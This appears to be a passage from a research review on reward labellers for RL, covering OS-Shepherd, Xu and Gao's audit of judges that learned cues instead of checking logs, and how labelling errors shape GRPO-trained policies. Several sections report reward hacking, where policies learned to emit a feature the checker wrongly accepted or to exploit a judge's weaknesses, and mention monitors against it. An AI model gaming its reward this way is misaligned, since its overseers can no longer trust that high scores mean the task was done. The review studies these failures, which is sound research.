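The largest test of a trained labeller for computer-use agents is of OS-Shepherd, a pair of models. Sun and colleagues built them after finding that the accurate prompted judges were too expensive for training. They trained the models on labels from prompted judges because labelling enough runs by hand would have cost too much.

The researchers collected 321,631 verdicts from several strong judges, about four per run, and varied which screenshots the judges saw. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed, yielding 96,600 training samples from 70,000 runs. Each sample includes a judge's verdict and written reasoning.

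Keeping only the runs on which the judges agree removes random errors but not errors the judges share. If every judge labels a failed run a success, that run enters the data with the wrong label. The filter also discards runs on which the judges disagree, which are often the most useful for training a new judge.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open vision-language model, first learned to imitate the written judgments. A short round of reinforcement learning, mostly on failures that looked like successes, then made it stricter. Training raised its accuracy on OSReward from 76.7% to 86.1%. The untrained model had accepted 98.9% of successes but caught only 59.9% of failures, and the trained one was right on about 86% of each. A 35-billion-parameter model trained the same way went from 82.2% to 85.6%, so the larger size brought little benefit.

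| Judge | Cost to label OSReward | Accuracy | J | Accuracy, hard subset | J, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | $1.36 | 76.7% | 0.59 | 39.4% | 0.12 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 0.73 | 60.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 0.76 | 57.0% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 0.74 | 56.3% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 0.80 | 67.3% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 0.80 | 69.7% | 0.39 |

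OS-Shepherd-9B costs 30 to 60 times less than the two most accurate judges, but only about a third less than Gemini 3 Flash, which needs no training. Measured by J, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both separate successes from failures slightly better than OS-Shepherd, on the full benchmark and on the hard subset. Sun and colleagues emphasise that their model is more accurate than the similarly priced judges on the hard subset, but 70% of the runs there are failures, so strict labelling raises accuracy.

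These prices also exclude the cost of the training labels. If each of the 321,631 verdicts had cost as much as one from GPT-5.5 on OSReward, the total would have been about $14,000, roughly the cost of labelling six modest training runs with GPT-5.5. The team has released the data and the models, so other users don't have to pay for the labels again and can run the small model on their own hardware.

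To see whether the training carried over, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of the hand-written checkers in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. On all three benchmarks, OS-Shepherd agreed with the checkers more often than any general open model did, including one with 397 billion parameters. It was especially good at catching failures that other open judges accepted.

The model's strictness was the main thing that carried over. The model caught more failures but recognised somewhat fewer successes, so Sun and colleagues describe balanced accuracy on these benchmarks as roughly flat. Most WebArena runs fail, so that trade-off alone raises accuracy there. The checkers also make mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure. The training data contained none of the test tasks, but it did cover some of the same environments, with runs on WebArena's websites and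 a larger set of phone runs built around AndroidWorld.

In all of these results, the models transferred to new tasks but still judged only whether the agent completed the task. They did poorly when rating the same runs on other criteria. About 61% of the training samples also required ratings of efficiency and of *alignment*, the absence of side effects, but the agreement filter checked only the verdict on success. The larger OS-Shepherd model scored 65.8 for efficiency and 47.7 for alignment, and giving every run the same alignment rating would score 50. GPT-5.5 scored higher on both with only a prompt.

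### Matching the labeller to the change

When only the tasks change, a trained reward model that uses a scoring layer or writes a verdict is a reasonable choice, especially if it was trained on varied data. It still needs to be tested on the new tasks, because the Bradley-Terry model that fell below chance had performed excellently on familiar ones. An implicit reward model is riskier, since it can fail when the text is only paraphrased.

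A prompted judge has the clearest advantage when the criterion is new, because it needs labelled outcomes only to check the prompt. Scalar reward models generally need retraining, as did most of the fine-tuned judges of 2024, even when their instructions stated the new criterion. A newer fine-tuned judge should be relied on only after tests show that its verdicts change when the criterion does.

Prompted judges and scalar reward models adapt most easily when the form of judgment changes, for example from grading single outcomes to comparing pairs. A scalar model's scores can already rank any two outcomes. The safest way to use a fine-tuned judge is to keep the format it was trained on and compare its grades with a program.

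A team with a new criterion could also combine the methods by using prompted judges to relabel its stored runs and then training a small model on the verdicts, as Sun and colleagues did for task success. The small model would take little compute to run, but it would learn the judges' shared mistakes. For side effects, which even the best prompted judges label poorly, the team would first need labels from people.

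## When a trained labeller learns a cue in the data

A trained labeller can score well on new tasks without applying the task definition. If the way researchers made the data left a cue in the examples, the labeller can learn that cue instead, and it will do just as well on any new task that contains it. OS-Shepherd's training carried over to other benchmarks. But in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained judges that scored almost 100% on held-out tasks, then lost up to 99 points after a change that left the correct answers the same.

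### Naming the faulty step

These judges did *failure attribution* rather than labelling success. They read the log of a failed run and named the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task to help developers debug agents. The task is hard for prompted judges. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, named the right step in 43% to 52% of logs that averaged 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of logs that averaged 29.

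Xu and Gao took their main data from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs with known faults. Its creators made each failed run by replaying the start of a successful one, adding an instruction to the agent's prompt to cause an error at a step they chose, and letting the agent continue.

The central experiment uses 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about finding and moving household objects. Each log has 30 steps. In one run, the agent opens a drawer and finds no book. At the next step it reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and heads to the sofa to put the book down. A good judge would catch this error by comparing the claim with the earlier steps.

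### Finding the error without checking anything

Inserting the errors had a side effect. After the faulty step, ALFAgent's logs contain actions and observations but no reasoning. The rule "pick the last step with reasoning" therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs, or 99.7%, without reading a word. (The one exception has no reasoning at any step.)

The wording of a step can also identify it as the faulty one. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that weighs the words and word pairs in each step, scores each step without seeing the others and picks the one with the highest score. It found all 311 errors on tasks that were not in its training data. The most informative words included "already", "so" and "now". Without the reasoning text, its accuracy was only 21.2%. In logs from a second agent, smolagents, the reasoning almost always continues to the last step, and the same kind of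 classifier still found 95.2% of the errors. Some of these steps may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader would also spot it from that step alone, so the wording isn't necessarily a by-product of inserting the error.

Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to name the faulty step. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and tested it only on tasks that were not in its training set. All four fine-tuned judges scored 99.7% or 100%. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 5.5% and the larger one 51.4%. GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, scored 58.8%.

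Keeping the training and test tasks separate stops a model from memorising answers, but the model can still learn to look for where the reasoning stops. In almost every run here, whatever the task, that was at the error. A model that uses this cue is right on all but one run, so further training has almost no mistakes to correct.

### Moving the cue

To find out what the judges relied on, Xu and Gao changed the logs but left the error where it was. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the error, about 21 per run, so that the reasoning continued to step 30. In one version, they filled every field with the same stock sentence about the run continuing. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a sentence for each field giving a purpose for the action at that step, without being told which step was faulty.

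| Version of the logs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 57.2% | 51.4% | 99.7%, 99.7% | 100%, 99.7% |
| Task-related reasoning after the error | 54.7% | 48.2% | 46.9% | 64.0%, 68.8% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Stock sentence after the error | 61.1% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 70.4%, 40.5% |
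| Stock sentence before the error | – | – | 53.1% | –, 99.7% | –, 100% |
| All reasoning removed | 15.1% | 15.1% | 9.6% | 8.7%, 15.8% | 8.4%, 8.4% |

The task-related reasoning lowered the fine-tuned judges' accuracy by 31 to 99 points and the prompted judges' accuracy by at most 9. The smaller fine-tuned model went from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong.

Extra text might distract any judge, so Xu and Gao ran several controls. With the same text added, the untrained Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 points and the word classifier, which cannot see where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0. Distraction therefore explains only a small part of the trained models' loss. In the second run of the smaller model, the stock sentence lowered the score by 59 points when it came after the error but did not lower it when it came before. The second run of the larger model is not very informative here, because the sentence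 lowered its score by only 1.3 points even after the error. Rewording the faulty step's reasoning did not noticeably change the accuracy of any judge tested. However, the new wording kept the original claims, and the word classifier still found 96% of the errors, so this control weakened the wording cue without removing it.

When the reasoning ran to step 30, the fine-tuned judges moved at most 8.4% of their previously correct answers there, so they had not learned exactly the rule "pick the last step with reasoning". The smaller model usually answered 29. This may be because the faulty step was never the last one in the training logs, so the model learned to look for the end of the reasoning but not to answer 30. Xu and Gao also measured accuracy, because counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the problem.

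Although its accuracy fell, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still labelled 64% to 69% of the altered logs correctly, more than either prompted judge. It may have learned to do some real checking, but it could also have been using the wording of the faulty step, since the word classifier scored 91.0% on the same logs.

### Inserted and natural errors

A fairer test would use mistakes that agents made on their own. AFTraj contains both natural and inserted mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, built it partly by inserting an error into a successful run and letting the agents continue from there. For natural failures, language models proposed which step was faulty and then voted on the proposals. A labeller reads the log one step at a time, and the step it names in its first alarm counts as its answer.

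Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier that is given only the current step. Each was right on 82 of the test set's 163 failures, or 50.3%, but only 36 of these were the same failures, and the two did well on different kinds of error. The table also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro as a prompted judge and a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the internal state of Qwen3-8B.

| Labeller | Inserted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) | Test set, 66% inserted | Equal mix |
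|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 59.2% |

If a share $w$ of the errors are inserted, the word classifier's lead over GPT-4.1, in percentage points, is

$$17.6\,w - 34.5\,(1-w)$$

This is zero when $w = 34.5/52.1$, or about 66%, which is the share of inserted errors in the test set. The classifier was right on 19 more inserted errors and 19 fewer natural ones, so it ties only because of this mix. With equal numbers of each, it would trail by 8.5 points. On natural errors alone, the only kind an agent makes in ordinary use, it would trail by 34.5. The probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro also swap ranks at 63% inserted errors, though with so few failures the true figure could be anywhere from 38% to 92%.

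The gap between inserted and natural errors may partly reflect subject matter, because every coding failure in the test was inserted. In another experiment, Xu and Gao used 468 failures from one domain, which covers web research and similar tasks, and trained classifiers on each kind of error separately. For inserted errors, a classifier that read a step's words was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 44.6% for one that saw mainly the step's role, position and length. For natural errors, the figures were 58.1% and 63.1%. The wording therefore helped only with inserted errors, but natural errors also contained cues, since role, position and length were enough to find most of them.

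GPT-4.1's lead on natural errors also needs some caution because the labels came from votes by language models. A prompted judge may score well partly because it makes the same mistakes as those models.

AgentForesight-7B, the judge that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained on AFTraj, shows a similar pattern. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, beat the best prompted judge's by 27 to 30 points in mathematics and coding, where at least 84% of the test failures were inserted. Its lead was 7 points in the remaining domain, where about a third of the failures were inserted. On the older benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, it named the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. That gap may overstate how well its training transferred, because the percentages match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each judge was scored only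 on runs where it raised an alarm. If so, the two found about the same number of faulty steps, and the trained judge's advantage was that it named fewer wrong ones.

### Four tests for a reward model

Xu and Gao's experiments amount to four tests that need no new human labels. They designed the tests for failure attribution, but each has a counterpart for a model that labels outcomes.

| Test | Method | Example for a reward model that labels computer-use runs |
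|---|---|---|
| Restricted input | Try to predict the label from a small part of the outcome | Predict success from the run's length or the agent's final message |
| Moved cue | Change the cue but not the correct label, then measure accuracy again | Add a confident claim of success to failed runs |
| Accuracy where the cue fails | Score the labeller on outcomes that the cue alone gets wrong | Use failed runs that end confidently and successful runs that end with doubts |
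| Changed mix or metric | Recompute the scores with other shares of each data source and other measures | Report true-positive and false-positive rates for each source of runs |

Prompted judges should take the same tests, given how much they rely on the agent's own account of a run.

A successful restricted-input test shows that a cue exists but doesn't show that the labeller uses it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were right 66.5% of the time when it could see the problem and 66.1% when it could not. In a related experiment, changing the numbers in the problem shifted a reward model's scores more than deleting the problem did. So the model used the problem when it was there, but could usually choose about as well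 from the solutions alone. There was also little room for a difference, because a single solution was right 64.4% of the time.

Changing a cue shows whether the labeller depends on it. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the formatting, length or tone of the preferred answer in a pair while keeping its main content. These edits often substantially changed the gap between the two answers' scores, and sometimes reversed the preference.

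*RM-Bench* (2024) provides pairs for measuring accuracy where the cue fails. In its hard set, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Liu and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model with 4 billion parameters that was right on 91.3% of pairs in which style favoured the better answer and 41.3% of the hard pairs. A model that judged only by style would score 100% and 0%, and one that ignored style would score about the same on both. Giving less weight in training to pairs that were sensitive to surface edits raised the hard score to 50.0%, which is still no better than guessing.

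This measure can make a labeller look better than it is if one ignores the errors it misses in other cases. On one set of 168 video-agent runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule "always pick the last step" missed. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so it was 7.1 points less accurate overall.

On some metrics, a useless labeller can score almost as well as a useful one. In Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge names all the faulty agents in a conversation, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. For reward labels, Youden's J similarly distinguishes useless labellers from useful ones.

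### From locating faults to labelling success

The ALFAgent judges were prompted for the step of the inserted error, so they only had to say where a run went wrong. On AFTraj, the judges also had to decide whether anything had gone wrong, but Xu and Gao's accuracy figures cover only the failed runs. A reward labeller decides whether a run succeeded, and the audit does not show that any reward model relies on a comparable cue to do this. The evidence for the fine-tuned judges' collapse also comes from one agent, one way of inserting errors and two small models, each trained on about 250 runs at a time. The risk of learning such a cue is probably greatest for reward models trained on artificial failures, such as the solutions with altered numbers that El Mansouri and colleagues used as test cases.

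The prompted judges in the ALFAgent experiment were robust but inaccurate. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 41% of the original logs and usually blamed a step after the error. When the faulty step contained a phrase like "repetitive loop", GPT-4.1 picked it in only 8 of 53 runs.

Newer judges have trouble too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families agreed on only 3 of 57 runs. Ten of the 57 were successful runs included as decoys, and the GPT-6 judges reported a faulty step in eight of them. Some disagreement is legitimate because a failure can have more than one cause. Xu and Gao counted only the benchmark's answer as correct, so a judge got no credit for naming a different but genuine mistake.

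## What labelling errors do to the trained policy

A policy can learn well from a labeller that makes many random errors, because the errors largely cancel out over thousands of outcomes. But if a labeller's errors reward something the policy can easily do more often, the policy can learn nothing useful, even when the labeller is almost always right. Accuracy measured before training doesn't distinguish these cases, so it only roughly predicts how good the trained policy will be.

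### How GRPO uses labels

Most of the evidence comes from language models trained with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular. One training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The labeller gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

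$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the labeller accepts two of eight answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

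### Why the signal scales with J

Suppose that the labeller's errors depend only on whether an outcome is truly good. Good outcomes then earn an average reward of TPR and bad ones FPR, a difference of $J$. If a share $b$ of outcomes is good, the average over all outcomes is

$$q = b\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot\text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + bJ$$

Subtracting this average from every reward does not change the difference, which is still $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the labels, $s=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so in a large group a good outcome's advantage is on average $J/s$ higher than a bad one's.

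Rad and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to predict how the share of good outcomes changes during training. In their simplest case, the policy chooses between one good and one bad outcome. An average training step changes the log-odds of the good outcome by an amount proportional to $b(1-b)$ times the advantage gap, and turning log-odds back into a probability adds another factor of $b(1-b)$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

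$$\frac{db}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

(The paper has the equivalent equation for the share of bad outcomes.) Every factor except $J$ is positive as long as the policy produces some good and some bad outcomes, so there are three regimes:

- **J above 0:** the share of good outcomes rises towards 1.
- **J equal to 0:** the share drifts without improving.
- **J below 0:** the share falls towards 0, and more training makes the policy worse.

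In this model, random errors affect how fast a policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes, provided that $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a labeller with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. This estimate is right if half of the outcomes are good and the labeller makes both kinds of error equally often. But if only one outcome in ten is good, the same labeller also increases $s$, so learning starts at about a third of the speed it would with a perfect labeller.

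### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They took the true labels from unit tests and flipped them at random to produce each combination of error rates. They did five runs per setting, each going through about 10,000 problems twice with eight programs per problem. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

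The last column below is the expected gap in advantage between a good and a bad program in a group of eight, assuming the policy solves the problem 12.8% of the time.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training | Change (points) | Expected gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 1.38 |
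| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.19 |

The direction of learning matched the sign of $J$, and the gains were larger when the expected gap was larger. The collapse in the last row was much bigger than expected from its weak signal. Rad and colleagues partly explain this by noting that a deteriorating policy may write programs that exceed the length limit. The software gave these a reward of 0, which would have lowered the effective $J$ further.

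At the same $J$ of 0.3, wrong acceptances harm the trained policy more than wrong rejections do. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite. Under them, the remaining errors shrink as $1/t^2$ if the labeller never rejects a good outcome and only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

The standard deviation explains the result better. When good programs are rare, a labeller that errs only by rejecting them gives almost every program a 0. The rewards then vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the advantage of the few programs it accepts. If two labellers have the same $J$, but one makes only wrong rejections and the other only wrong acceptances, the first gives the stronger signal when fewer than half of the outcomes are good, and the second does when more than half are. These policies never solved more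 than about a fifth of the problems, so the finding may not hold on easier tasks. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the two labellers should give the same average signal.

The experiment was too short to show whether noisy labels eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones. It also left out the *KL penalty*, a common addition that discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. With the penalty, the equation predicts that the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower $J$ moves that point closer to the starting model, so longer training can't make up for the errors.

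### Errors the policy can learn to produce

The equation does not apply when errors depend on a feature of the outcome, such as its format or a particular word. If the labeller accepts any outcome with that feature, the policy can get rewards by producing the feature instead of doing the task.

Suppose that a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and that the labeller's only error is to accept any answer with a certain feature. At first, only 1% of answers are wrong and have the feature, so the false-positive rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, and $J$ is 0.98. But an answer with the feature always earns a 1, while the policy's other answers earn a 1 only about 40% of the time. The policy can also use the feature on every question, whereas it has to work out each correct answer separately. As the policy produces the feature more often, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls. Once every answer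 has the feature, every answer earns a 1, so all the advantages are zero and the labels no longer change the policy.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that systematic labelling errors can stall learning or cause collapse even when they are rare at first, whereas random errors mostly slow learning. In one controlled experiment with arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with correct labels was right 85.6% of the time. When the checker also accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. When a different phrase triggered acceptance, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

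The damage from a faulty checker depended on how often the policy produced the wrongly accepted feature at the start of training and how much extra reward the feature earned. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. In the same study, when a perfect checker replaced the faulty one every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature.

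Ordinary judges can cause the same kind of failure even when no one deliberately introduces errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed when a yes-or-no judge supplied the reward.

The policy cannot exploit every systematic error. The weak tests in MBPP's Python exercises reward only particular bugs on particular problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points, changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and did not become more common over 800 steps.

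Wrong answer keys do more harm. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10% of the keys with the model's own wrong answers, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

Wrongly rejecting a whole type of good outcome can also stall learning, because the policy never receives a reward for it. Sometimes the policy adapts instead, as when one policy learned to answer in Chinese because a checker rejected answers in English.

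### When random errors do lasting damage

A policy can still improve greatly when many of its rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

The effect of labelling errors also depends on which labels are wrong. In another study, flipping all the labels in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual labels lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that if all the answers in a group are wrong, flipping every label still leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping only one label in such a group gives that wrong answer a large advantage.

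The model being trained can matter even more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. With a fixed number of passes over the data and a KL penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Their set-up lacked *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change the policy. Adding it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

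Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and labelling errors may harm Qwen models less than others. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of 0, so they should not have improved accuracy. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

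Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping strengthens behaviour the model already has. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data, since when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Either way, a rising score for one of these models on that benchmark doesn't prove that the labels were accurate enough.

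### Does accuracy before training predict the result?

Large differences in labeller accuracy usually affect how well the trained policy performs. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for labellers of mathematics and engineering solutions, compared a varied set of labellers with the policies trained on their rewards. Differences in accuracy accounted for 92% to 94% of the variation in the policies' average scores. Gupta and Joshi report from *VerifyBench* (2025), which tests labellers that have a reference answer, that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

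Random errors do not easily explain the harm at 81% accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, 81% accuracy gives a $J$ of 0.62, and the policy should still learn at that value if the errors are random. The judges may have been less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the test, or the policy may have learned to give answers that they mislabel.

When a labeller is already good, making it more accurate improves the policy much less. xVerify, the fine-tuned judge of mathematics answers, is far more accurate than a common matching rule, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. This is roughly consistent with the equation. A rule that accepts 86% of correct answers and very few wrong ones already has a $J$ above 0.8, so even perfect labels would speed up learning by only about a fifth.

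*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found similarly small gains. It trained models to follow instructions using a checklist for each request, and stronger judges generally produced better policies. But when the checklists came from the true constraints, replacing a 20-billion-parameter judge with a 120-billion-parameter one raised the final score only from 85.9% to 86.6%. When the policy's starting model was the judge, the policy did not improve, starting at 73.9% and ending at 73.8%.

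Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that scores answers against a checklist. It trained better policies than specialised reward models, even though it was less accurate on RewardBench.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compares 12 judges that grade medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They then used the judges to train Qwen3 models and had the same three reference models score the results.

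Very inaccurate judges trained poor policies, but agreement with the references did not reliably identify the judge that trained the best policy. On the full medical test, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references better than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76, but Gemma trained one of the best policies, while Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before training. Qwen3 8B was judging answers from a model that started as a copy of itself, as in the failed *Soft-SVeRL* run, so it may have missed the same errors that the policy made.

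The study suggests that the mismatch arises partly because F1 counts every rubric criterion equally, while the reward weights some more heavily and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same question. An expensive judge may therefore not be worth its price. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers singled out Gemma after seeing how well the policies trained with it performed, and they never trained a policy with Opus.

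Few other studies allow this kind of test. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of labellers for robot policies, notes that researchers rarely report both a labeller's agreement and the resulting policy improvement.

Researchers can also measure errors during training. *VeriCUA* (2026) did this for a computer-use agent by comparing every verdict in two training runs with a programmed check of the result. A judge trained for the task agreed with the check 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the same judge without that training. The trained judge also wrongly rejected fewer successes, with a false-negative rate of 4.6% instead of 10.0%. Most of its remaining disagreements with the check were therefore wrong acceptances, which a policy can learn to exploit.

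### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of similar accuracy leading to different policies. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct scores and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings from 0 to 9. Some judges gave only a rating, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to copy the large model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, but two were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

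The researchers then trained three policies with these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rating only | 87.8 | Low, after an early peak |
| 14B, rating only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
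| 4B, reasoning, copied then reinforced | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, copied then reinforced | 89.3 | High |

Every policy earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained it, but only those trained with the 4B judge that had copied the large model's reasoning also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. That judge was less accurate than either 14B judge, and its agreement differed from the other 4B judge's by less than one point. Larger judges that gave only a rating delayed the decline in scores from gpt-oss-120b but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

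The high scores don't mean that reasoning judges trained better policies. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in gpt-oss-120b. A different judge on a public benchmark also gave this policy's answers high scores. The experiment shows that agreement before training poorly predicts what a policy will learn, and that high scores from a stronger judge afterwards don't establish that the policy improved.

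Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, likewise found that the accuracy of probes and judges before training poorly predicted how well they worked as monitors during training.

### Ties and constant scores

A labeller can also fail by giving every answer in a group the same score. On hard tasks, this happens even with perfect labels. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight answers contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical labels. A judge that is too lenient or too coarse creates more ties.

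In an extreme example, Han, Shi and colleagues (*Correct Is Not Enough*, 2026) trained a model to write plans that a second, fixed model used to write code. Half of the reward came from testing the code. The other half was a score for the plan's quality, multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate.

When Qwen2.5-7B provided the quality score from a prompt, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 plans, so the score could hardly affect which plan in a group had the highest reward. After training with this score, the system solved 51.5% of problems on four coding benchmarks, slightly fewer than the 52.3% it solved with the code tests as the only reward. A supervised reward model trained on good plans and deliberately flawed versions of them raised the result to 54.9%. The model's ability to tell similar plans apart evidently helped, although artificial flaws can teach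 a labeller misleading cues. The prompted judge was small and old, and a current one might have used more of the scale.

Finer scores can help training even when they are less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each rubric criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They measured the share of answer pairs with equal rewards and the share of groups in which every answer had the same reward. For example, in a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still provides a training signal because its rewards are not all equal.

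Ratings reduced ties in all eight training settings and uniform groups in seven. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The evidence is weaker across both judges, where ratings led in 10 of 16 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 23% of the time, and many of the differences were small.

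By contrast, asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one reply instead of separately produced more uniform groups in every setting and usually lowered accuracy. The policy did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

A judge's scores can agree with the correct scores better overall than they do among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and 67% of the pairs were tied. Most of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts had better answers in general. GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of answers to the same prompt, so that part of the agreement would contribute nothing to training.

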